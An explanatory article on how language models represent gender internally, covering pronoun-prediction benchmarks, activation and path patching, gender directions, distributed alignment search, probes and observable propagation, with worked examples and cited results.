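# How language models represent gender internally: pronoun prediction, gender directions and how far they generalise

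## Gender cues, gendered predictions and the parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Autoregressive models, the kind behind chatbots, write by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text. Given "Mary went home because", such a model puts most of its probability on " she". If the name is John instead, " he" becomes more likely than " she". Something related to gender must therefore differ inside the network between the two texts. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have tried to find that difference and to learn whether it is also involved when a model predicts " she" for a nurse.

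### What gives gender away in a prompt

A gender cue is the part of a prompt from which a reader could infer gender. English nouns don't have grammatical gender as French and German nouns do, so the cues lie in names, word meanings and social associations. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) sorts them into five kinds for a benchmark of gendered prompts. The table lists each kind with the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave to the expected pronoun.

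| Gender cue | Example | Kind of gender | " she" after feminine cues | " he" after masculine cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Mary went home because" | factual, by convention | 79% | 77% |
| Explicit gender indicator | "The woman went home because" | factual | 57% | 52% |
| Gendered noun | "The sister went home because" | factual | 55% | 66% |
| Stereotyped occupation or trait | "The nurse went home because" | stereotypical | 15% | 55% |
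| Pronoun | "She identifies as" | factual | not tested | not tested |

The last row is empty because the benchmark uses pronouns only to predict other things, such as the word "female". Many sentences continue with "because the" or "because it", so a figure of 55% need not mean that the model is unsure of a sister's gender.

Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, so someone who writes "my sister" and then calls her "he" has, in ordinary usage, made a mistake. Stereotypical gender is a guess from a social association, such as the one between nurses and women, so "The nurse went home because he" is not a mistake. Linguists call these lexical gender and social gender, and social gender varies with time and place. People who want to reduce bias in a model would like to keep factual gender and remove stereotypical gender, which is easy only if the model handles them separately.

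Veloso and Schütze take their stereotyped words from earlier word lists. Some entries are less obviously stereotyped than "nurse", such as the feminine adjectives "honest" and "loyal". This may help explain the lopsided row in the table. Perhaps the model tends to predict " he" whenever a cue is weak, or perhaps the feminine list is less stereotyped than the masculine one. The averages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

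Whether names belong under factual gender is disputed. Veloso and Schütze put them there because earlier interpretability work did, but they concede that the assumption can be wrong. "Mary" is associated with women because of a convention about whom parents give the name to, not because of its meaning. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) collects the ways such conventions fail. Parents tend to give the names Nicola and Andrea to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany. Alex has no settled gender in the US or Canada, many Chinese names carry no gender association in Roman letters, and associations change over the decades. The paper cites an evaluation of software that infers gender and race from names, which compared the output with self-reports from nearly 20,000 social science authors. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% across tools. Errors about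 gender misgender people, and this harm falls mostly on trans and non-binary people.

This objection matters less for a study of a model's internals than for a count of women among authors. The study needs only the association between name and gender that the model learned from its training text, and for "Mary" that association is strong. In the table, the model's pronoun predictions are more certain after names than after "woman". But the objection does limit what such a study shows. Veloso and Schütze use ten feminine and ten masculine names, all familiar English ones (Lisa, Karen, Gary, Sean), and their results may not carry over to less common names. Gautam and colleagues cite a century of Israeli population records in which the frequent names belonged to 91% of people but made up under 3% of all names.

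### Why researchers picked pronouns

Pronoun prediction became a favourite test case largely because it is convenient. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. " She" and " he", with their leading spaces, are single tokens, so one prediction step gives the answer. The probability is also concentrated on the expected pronoun, whereas thousands of words could follow "Mary is a". Veloso and Schütze found that Llama gave at most 0.04% of its probability to the expected noun or occupation after a name, compared with nearly 80% to the expected pronoun.

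Minimal pairs, meaning prompts that differ in one word, are very easy to make, for example by replacing Mary with John. But methods that compare two runs position by position need prompts with the same number of tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how the small 2019 model GPT-2 picks between two names, drew its names from a list of 100 English first names, each one token long. Rare names usually break into several tokens, so this requirement again favours common ones.

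Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, treat predicting a pronoun from a "traditionally gendered" name as a benign task that could help explain a biased one, predicting an occupation from a name. When a model without alignment training continues "My friend [NAME] is an excellent", it is more likely to write "programmer" after a man's name and "nurse" after a woman's. If both predictions depend on the same internal mechanism, researchers can learn about occupational bias by studying pronoun prediction, and removing the mechanism will damage both predictions.

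### From "Mary" to " she"

Most of this research is on decoder-only transformers. Interpretability researchers now commonly use the description of these models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the equations.

A language model might split "Mary went home because" into four tokens. For each token, it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, the open model that Dunefsky and Cohan studied, each vector has 2,048 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Each of the model's 24 layers reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A later layer can't overwrite an earlier contribution, but it can cancel it by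 adding its negative. After the last layer, the model predicts the fifth token from the residual stream at " because".

The vector at " because" initially holds no information about Mary, so a model without layers could only predict whatever usually follows the word "because". Information about gender has to move from the first position to the fourth, and attention heads are the only components that move information between positions.

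GPT-Neo-1.3B has 16 attention heads in each layer, working side by side. At position $i$, a head adds this to the residual stream:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to 1. The head's query-key (QK) part sets those weights by scoring position $i$ against itself and every earlier position. Its output-value (OV) part, the matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two parts are completely separable. A head that helped with this prompt would have a QK part that puts a high weight on "Mary" when the head runs at " because", and an OV part that extracts gender from Mary's vector and drops most of the rest. Attention only reaches backwards, so "went home" never affects the vector at "Mary".

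After the heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 8,192 per layer in GPT-Neo-1.3B. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its output weights, scaled by the result, to the stream. In principle, a neuron at the position of "Mary" could respond to many women's names and write one common "feminine" vector for later heads to copy, but whether models work this way has to be tested.

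The unembedding matrix turns the final vector at " because" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A researcher can therefore split the logit for " she" into contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. This split counts only direct contributions, so it would attribute nothing to the imagined neuron at "Mary", whose effect reaches the output through a head.

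### The logit difference

The usual measure of a pronoun prediction is the logit difference: the logit of " she" minus the logit of " he". The softmax exponentiates, so the difference fixes the odds between the two tokens:

$$\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})} = e^{\,\ell_{\text{she}} - \ell_{\text{he}}}$$

A difference of 2 means odds of $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, in favour of " she". Zero means even odds, and −2 means 7.4 to 1 for " he".

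The logit difference is a better measure than the probability of " she" alone. A component of the model may raise the logits of all pronouns after "because", which makes " she" more likely for reasons unrelated to gender. Such a component adds equally to both logits, so it cancels out in the difference. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference in general for this reason, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that it can detect components that work against the right answer. The two measures can differ considerably. On the name task of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small preferred the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, but the right name's average probability was only 49%.

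### Activation patching on Mary and John

Splitting up the logits does not establish what the model would have predicted if some component had behaved differently. To find that out, researchers intervene. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "Mary went home because", and the researcher saves its activations.
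2. In the corrupted run, it processes "John went home because", and the researcher records the logit difference.
3. In the patched run, it processes the John prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one head at " because", with the value saved from the Mary run.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The patch has recovered half the gap. The researcher repeats this for every head, or every layer and position, and gets a map of where the difference between Mary and John affects the prediction.

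Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting coarsely, by patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position. Two of the results are known in advance. Patching the name before the first layer recovers the full effect, because the prompts differ only there. Patching the last position, " because", after the last layer also recovers it, because the model computes its answer from that vector. In the layers between, the effect fades at the name and grows at the last position as attention heads carry gender information from one to the other.

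Patching clean activations into the corrupted run, as here, is called denoising. It finds activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches activations from the John run into the Mary run, and finds activations that the behaviour needs. The two methods often give different results. If two heads both carry Mary's gender and either is enough, noising one of them changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main heads that copied the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. If the model instead needs two heads together, denoising either one alone restores nothing.

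A patch can only trace the effects of what differs between the two prompts. With Mary and John that is mostly an advantage, because the machinery for detecting that a pronoun is due and any constant lean towards " he" are the same in both runs, so neither shows up. Replacing "Mary" with "The person" would be messier, since it removes the name along with the gender. But Mary and John differ in more than gender, so a component that responds to one particular name will show up too, and averaging over many pairs of names only partly deals with that. The result also doesn't automatically extend to other sentences. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) makes the dataset part of the definition of the behaviour, because the same part of a network can do quite different things on different text.

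### Path patching

An ordinary patch disturbs everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show whether a head raises " she" directly or supplies a later head that does. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to a chosen route. To test whether an early head A affects the pronoun through a later head B, the researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the Mary prompt again with A's output taken from the John run and all other heads frozen at their Mary values. The researcher records the input B would have received in that run, then runs the Mary prompt once more, normally except that B gets the recorded input. The drop in the " she" minus " he" difference measures the effect of the route from A through B. Wang and colleagues average such drops over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

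B has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so the researcher can patch each one alone to test whether A changes where B attends or what B copies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths and scored each set by the proportion of an effect it explains. Their test case showed that a simple explanation can miss most of an effect. In a two-layer model, they studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. The standard minimal account of these heads explained 28% of their effect, and a first revision with more paths explained 49%.

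### What "he" and "she" leave out

The standard setup compares " she" with " he" and ignores every other pronoun. Veloso and Schütze say they use it because most related work does and because the models they tested rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. They acknowledge that this choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary identities.

The logit difference between " she" and " he" also ignores the probability given to other pronouns. A model that gives 37% to " she", 5% to " he" and 58% to " they" has a logit difference of 2, and so does a model that gives 88% to " she" and 12% to " he". An intervention that shifted probability from both gendered pronouns to " they" in equal proportion would not change the measure, however much it changed what the model writes. Singular "they" and neopronouns such as "xe" therefore need other measurements, as do languages that mark gender on nouns and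 adjectives.

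## When a direction in a model counts as a gender feature

Patching the whole vector at "Mary" swaps everything the model has computed about the name, not just gender. Researchers who want to isolate gender usually look for a direction, which is a vector $a$ of length 1. The position of an activation $x$ along it is the dot product $x \cdot a$. If this number is high after women's names and low after men's, $a$ looks like a gender direction.

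The phrase covers three claims that papers often run together:

1. An observer can decode gender along the direction, meaning that $x \cdot a$ alone is enough to tell women's names from men's.
2. The model uses the direction, so its choice of pronoun depends on $x \cdot a$.
3. Pushing along the direction changes the output. If a researcher adds a multiple of $a$ to the activation, " she" becomes more likely.

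A direction that the model uses will normally pass the decoding and pushing tests, but a direction can also pass both tests when the model relies on something else.

### The gender direction in word embeddings

Researchers found gender directions in word embeddings before today's language models existed. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers in each word's vector. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", and also "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

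"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" placed occupations along the difference between the word vectors for "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protege furthest towards "he". The positions correlated (0.51) with American crowd workers' ratings of how gender-stereotyped each occupation is.

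A single pair of words gives a noisy direction because the words can have other meanings. "Man" is also a verb, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt from a new rule, a sense "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "her" and "his", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. It accounted for the majority of the variation, far more than the first component of ten random vectors does.

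But some pairs predicted a word's gender better than others. Crowd workers supplied 100 words gendered by definition and 100 gendered by stereotype, and the researchers classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. With "she" and "he", they classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones correctly. With "Mary" and "John", the figures were 75% and 87%. Definitional and stereotypical gender therefore lay along much the same direction in this embedding, although the names worked better for stereotyped words than for definitional ones.

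To remove the stereotypes, they deleted the gender component $g$ from every word that ought to be neutral, and rescaled the rest to length 1:

$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

After this step, "nurse" has a dot product of exactly zero with $g$. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both words in a pair.

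Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the gender information remained. They took the 1,000 words that were most gendered before the treatment, excluding words like "mother", and used a clustering algorithm to split the treated vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original genders 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the untreated vectors. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 treated words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

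This clustering method assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, which effectively draws a flat boundary between them. So another direction, at right angles to the deleted one, still separated most of the words. That direction may partly have reflected subject matter. The masculine list included "teammates" and "knee surgery", and sports words would probably cluster even in an embedding free of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean masculine but are similar for other reasons. The distinction matters little for bias, because software that ranks job applicants could use the subject matter just as well. But finding one direction that decodes gender doesn't show that it is the only one, and attempts to erase gender from language models face the same problem.

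### A direction that later layers ignore

An embedding has no later layers, so asking whether its gender direction is used only makes sense once someone builds a system on top of it. We can ask this of a language model directly. As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream at " because" consists of two numbers, and later layers compute the " she" minus " he" logit difference as three times the second.

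| Name in the prompt | First number | Second number | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| John | −4 | −1 | −3 |

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. In this example, a probe that uses only the first number gets the gender right every time. Replacing Mary's first number with John's gives (−4, 1). The probe's prediction changes to masculine, but the logit difference is still +3 and the model still predicts " she". Replacing the second number instead gives (4, −1) and a logit difference of −3.

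Real models can easily contain such leftovers, because the vector at each position contributes to predictions at many later positions, and a probe can detect information that a given prediction doesn't use. The probe is trained only on activations and labels, so training doesn't favour the number that later layers use. If the first number is the less noisy of the two, the trained probe will give it most of the weight.

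### Reading gender and changing it

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three versions. In the first, word pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" differ by parallel vectors. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector can change the concept. They prove how these versions are related at the unembedding, the model's last step.

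Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final vector after a text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding vector of a word $y$. The logit of each word is the dot product of the two, so the logit difference is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{she} \mid x)}{P(\text{he} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top \big(\gamma(\text{she}) - \gamma(\text{he})\big)$$

Suppose that the differences $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$, $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and so on are all positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma$, the output-side direction. Then $\lambda(x)^\top \bar\gamma$ gives the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive scale that differs between pairs. The model must use this direction at the last step, because the unembedding only takes dot products, but it may not use the direction in earlier layers.

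The output-side direction also leaves out traits that happen to correlate with gender in a dataset, because it comes from words that differ only in gender. A probe can pick up these correlations. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, for example, a probe for gender would partly learn to detect French.

The input-side direction, $\bar\lambda$, comes from pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The final vectors for the two texts must give different odds for gender but the same odds for every concept that can vary independently of it. If all such pairs differ along one direction, adding it to a final vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "roi" more likely relative to "king". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this selectivity in its definition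 of a linearly represented concept.

The best direction for reading gender is usually different from the best one for changing it. In an invented example, the output-side direction is (1, 0) for feminine words and (1, 1) for French words. Adding (1, 0) to the final vector raises the log-odds of both feminine and French words by 1. Changing gender alone requires adding a vector at right angles to (1, 1), such as (1, −1).

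Park and colleagues provide a way to compute one direction from the other. Ordinary angles between word vectors are a poor guide, because they are partly arbitrary: multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ changes the angles but leaves every probability the same. They therefore define a causal inner product, under which any two concepts that can vary freely of each other are at right angles. Gender and language are such concepts, since English and French together have "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They assume that such concepts are also unrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly drawn word is French says little about its gender. Under that assumption, one workable choice is

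$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Multiplying $\bar\gamma$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ then gives $\bar\lambda$, up to scale. This is convenient because word pairs are easy to list, whereas texts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. The formula is one member of a family, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for preferring it. In experiments on LLaMA-2, they found linear representations for a variety of concepts.

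One objection is that a word pair doesn't specify its own concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and are neighbours in a pack of cards. Using many pairs should reduce the effect of such coincidences. More seriously, a forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the right angles appear practically everywhere, including between concepts where the theory gives no reason to expect them. If so, finding gender at right angles to some other concept is weak evidence for the theory. The formalism also treats gender as having two values. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether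 a text is about an animal. An account of gender beyond "he" and "she" would need a similar extension.

Even when pushing along a direction generally works, it may fail on some inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested pushes on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants and found that the size of the effect varied between inputs. Pushes were more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the direction. This suggests that good decoding along a direction is some evidence that a push will work, though Braun did not test gender.

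### Distributed alignment search

Park and colleagues' theorems apply to the final vector. In the middle of a model, a researcher has to find out by experiment which directions later layers use. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for such a direction by trial and error. For gender and a single direction, it works like this:

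1. Choose a layer and a position, for example the residual stream at " because" after layer 10, and start with a random direction $a$ of length 1.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "Mary went home because", and on a source prompt, "John went home because". Save the two activations, $b$ and $s$.
3. Give the base activation the source's position along $a$, and leave everything at right angles to $a$ alone:

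$$b_{\text{new}} = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

4. Let the remaining layers run on $b_{\text{new}}$ and record the probability of " he", which should be high if $a$ carries the gender that the model uses.
5. Adjust $a$ by gradient descent to raise that probability, without changing the model's own weights. Repeat over many pairs of prompts.
6. Test the finished direction on new pairs. The share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted pronoun is the interchange intervention accuracy.

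The middle step is ordinary activation patching restricted to one direction. In the full method, a researcher can test several variables at once and give each a subspace of several dimensions. The method then rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues explain the need for rotation with a two-neuron network that computes "P and Q". Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of P and Q. The output is the sum of the neurons minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true". When P is false and Q is true, the neurons are at −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2. When both are true, the first neuron is at 0.60. If the first neuron represented P, copying that 0.60 into the first case would make the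 output positive, but it only rises to −0.26. A researcher who patches single neurons would conclude that the network has no separate representation of P. Rotating the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees recovers P and Q exactly, and swaps along the rotated axes then work every time.

Because DAS trains on the model's output, it can't select the ignored number in the earlier example, where every swap leaves the output unchanged. But if the search is flexible enough, this training may find a direction that makes the model work in a way it never does on its own. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on random networks that had learned nothing. It couldn't raise accuracy above chance when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the input. They take this as reassurance that DAS doesn't create behaviour from nothing, though language models also have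 large vectors.

A subspace can also pass the test but hold something other than the feature it is named for. In BERT, an older language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another. But it split almost perfectly into two parts, which held the identities of the two words. If editing a subspace flips the pronoun, that subspace might likewise hold the identity of the name, although a single direction has much less capacity to do so.

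### Names and pronouns in Pythia

Two studies have compared DAS with probes on gender. Both used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order, with prompts of the form "John walked because".

In *pyvene*, a paper about a software library for interventions, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested pronoun prediction with names from a list of 47 typically male and 10 typically female ones. The largest model they used, Pythia-6.9B, always predicted the expected pronoun. At every layer and every position in the prompt, they trained a linear probe to predict the pronoun and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction they could change to flip it. The probe reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere, but DAS succeeded at far fewer layers and positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that a probe can do well on representations that have no causal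 role in the task.

The conclusion is right, but the probe may have succeeded partly because the list has only 57 names, while each activation has thousands of numbers. With that many numbers, a linear probe can usually separate 57 points into any two groups, even groups unrelated to gender. Wu and colleagues don't report testing the probe on names left out of its training. The list is also unbalanced, so if the prompts used all names equally often, a probe that always output " he" would be right 82% of the time.

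*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks including one on gender, tests probes more strictly by patching along the probe's own direction. For each method of finding a direction, Arora and colleagues used 400 training prompts and 100 test prompts, and applied the same one-dimensional swap as in DAS. The score is how far the swap moves the logit difference towards the other pronoun, so a swap that took it from +3 to −3 would score 6. They took the score at the best position in each layer and averaged these scores over layers.

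They also measured how much of each score came from the flexibility of the method. In a control task, they replaced " he" with " dog" and " she" with " give", and trained DAS to produce those words. Pythia has no mechanism that leads from John to " dog", so any success on the control task comes from DAS's search. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. The table gives the gender results for Pythia-6.9B.

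| Method | How it chooses the direction | Shift in logit difference | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | best at flipping the output | 4.18 | 3.15 |
| Linear probe | best at predicting the label | 3.58 | 4.08 |
| Difference in means | average feminine minus average masculine activation | 1.37 | 1.99 |
| Principal component | greatest variation, ignoring labels | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | best separation relative to the spread within each gender | 0.05 | 0.04 |
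| Random direction | chance | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole-vector swap | no direction, replaces everything | 3.81 | 4.20 |

A shift of 4.18 multiplies the odds of the other pronoun by about 65. DAS gave larger shifts on the gender task than the probe in eight of the nine models tested, but the probe was more selective in five of them. At a well-chosen position, swapping along the probe's direction shifts the pronoun prediction nearly as much as DAS does, which fits the pyvene result. A probe can find a direction that the model uses, but researchers can't tell from the probe's accuracy at which layers and positions the model uses it.

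The clearest example of a direction that can label gender but hardly influences the pronoun comes from linear discriminant analysis. The method is designed to separate the two genders, but it did barely better than chance at changing the pronoun, possibly because 400 prompts were too few to estimate the spread of such large vectors.

Replacing Mary's entire vector with John's (bottom row) shifts the logit difference by 3.81, less than swapping the single DAS direction does. This could be harmless, since DAS searches for the direction with the largest effect, while John's vector comes from a real prompt. But it may also be a sign that swapping the DAS direction puts the model into a state that no real name would produce.

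### The dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching an activation along a direction can change the output as if it had changed a feature, when it has actually switched on a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. The information in the patch comes from a part of the activation that has no effect on the output by itself.

Adding a third number to the earlier example reproduces the problem. This number is 0 after every name, but if it were anything else, later layers would multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the logit difference:

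$$\text{logit difference} = 3h_2 + 1.5h_3$$

Mary's activation is now (4, 1, 0) and John's is (−4, −1, 0). Consider the direction $a = (1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the ignored first number with the dormant third one. Mary's position along it is $4/\sqrt{2}$ and John's is $-4/\sqrt{2}$, so it decodes gender perfectly. Moving Mary's activation to John's position along $a$ changes it to (0, 1, −4). The logit difference becomes 3 − 6 = −3, the same as John's.

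The patch has flipped the pronoun completely, but the second number, which the model actually uses, still has Mary's value. Patching the first number alone does nothing because later layers ignore it, and patching the third alone does nothing because it is 0 for both names. The patch works only by combining the two. The DAS objective depends only on the output, so this direction scores as well as the true one, (0, 1, 0).

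Makelov and colleagues ask for further evidence that a patched subspace is faithful to how the model works, but they don't conclude that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the people behind DAS, dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but say the examples have moved the field forward.

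A test could be too strict if it rejected every direction that includes a part the model ignores. In the three-number example, the plain difference between Mary and John lies along (4, 1, 0), most of which is the ignored first number. The test would reject this direction, although swapping along it flips the pronoun through the second number, which the model uses. It makes more sense to delete the ignored part and patch again. For (4, 1, 0), that leaves the second number, and the patch still works. For (1, 0, 1), it leaves the third number, which is the same for both names, so the patch no longer works.

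This check is easy when a single known matrix reads the activation, as with the neurons in an MLP layer. It is harder for the residual stream, because many later components read it and a researcher has to find by experiment which parts don't matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with an explicit subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour, which at least lets researchers measure the ignored part.

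Another check is whether the patched activation resembles any that the model produces without patching. In the example, no name gives a third number of −4. The other checks guard against the search finding a direction only because it is flexible: repeating it with arbitrary labels such as " dog" and " give", testing the direction on names and sentences not used in training, and comparing the result with swapping the whole vector. A gender direction that passes only on 57 names in one sentence frame may be specific to that frame.

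Observable propagation, Dunefsky and Cohan's method, computes a direction from the weights that read the activation. In the example, it would give a multiple of (0, 3, 1.5), which leaves out the ignored number but includes the dormant one.

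## Computing gender directions from the model's weights

Observable propagation finds a gender direction without the training that probes and DAS need. Dunefsky and Cohan start from an output, such as the " she" minus " he" difference, and work backwards through the model to find the direction in an earlier activation that affects that output. For a path that runs only through attention heads, the method needs no prompts.

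### Observables and feature vectors

An observable is a fixed weighted sum of the output logits. It can be written as a vector $n$ with one number for every token in the vocabulary. For subject pronouns, the number is 1 for " she", −1 for " he" and 0 for everything else, so the dot product of $n$ with the logits is the usual logit difference. The object observable does the same for " her" and " him". To measure feminine pronouns in general, a researcher could put 1 on both " she" and " her" and −1 on both " he" and " him". Observables can also go beyond two genders. For example, one with 1 on " they" and −½ on each of " she" and " he" would detect shifts that the standard logit difference misses.

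The central step is one line of algebra. Suppose some part of the model is a linear map, which turns its input $x$ into $Wx$. Then

$$n \cdot (Wx) = n^\top W x = (W^\top n) \cdot x$$

The vector $y = W^\top n$ is the feature vector of the observable for that part of the model. Its dot product with the input gives the exact value of the observable, so no training is needed.

At the last step, $W$ is the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and the feature vector for subject pronouns is $W_U^\top n$. This vector is the difference between unembedding vectors in Park and colleagues' formula. Observable propagation carries it back to earlier layers.

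### From the pronoun back to the name

An attention head isn't linear, because its attention weights depend on the text. If the researcher treats them as constants, what remains is linear. With vectors now written as columns, the contribution of position $j$ to the observable at position $i$ is

$$a_{ij}\; n \cdot (W_U W_{OV}\, x_j) = a_{ij}\, (W_{OV}^\top W_U^\top n) \cdot x_j$$

The feature vector $y = W_{OV}^\top W_U^\top n$ depends only on the model's weights. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ scales the result for a given prompt.

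In a made-up example, the final vector at " because" has two numbers, and the logit difference is twice the first, so $W_U^\top n = (2, 0)$. One head brings information from "Mary" with this OV matrix:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head writes three times the name's second number into the first place at " because", and the name's first number into the second place. The feature vector at the name is therefore $W_{OV}^\top (2, 0) = (0, 6)$. Gender lies along the first number at " because" but along the second at "Mary", so using the " because" direction at the name would miss it.

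Heads can also affect the output through other heads. If head A copies something that head B later copies to the last position, the feature vector for that route is $W_A^\top W_B^\top W_U^\top n$, and longer chains add more matrices. A head therefore has one feature vector for its direct effect on the output and another for each route through later heads, and these vectors can point in quite different directions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns against ignoring the indirect routes. When a component works mainly through a later head, multiplying its output directly by the unembedding measures only a side effect, and the paper criticises many studies for still interpreting components this way.

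The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of heads in each path. GPT-Neo-1.3B has 384 heads and more than 70,000 possible paths through two of them, so in practice a researcher has to pick out the strong paths and work backwards from those.

### MLPs and layer normalisation

An MLP layer is nonlinear, so it has no single matrix to transpose. Dunefsky and Cohan replace it with a linear approximation. If $f$ is the MLP and $g(x) = n \cdot f(x)$ is the value of the observable after it, then near a chosen point $x_0$

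$$g(x) \approx g(x_0) + \nabla g(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla g(x_0)$ takes the place of the feature vector. The researcher can then use it as the observable for the next component down and continue as before.

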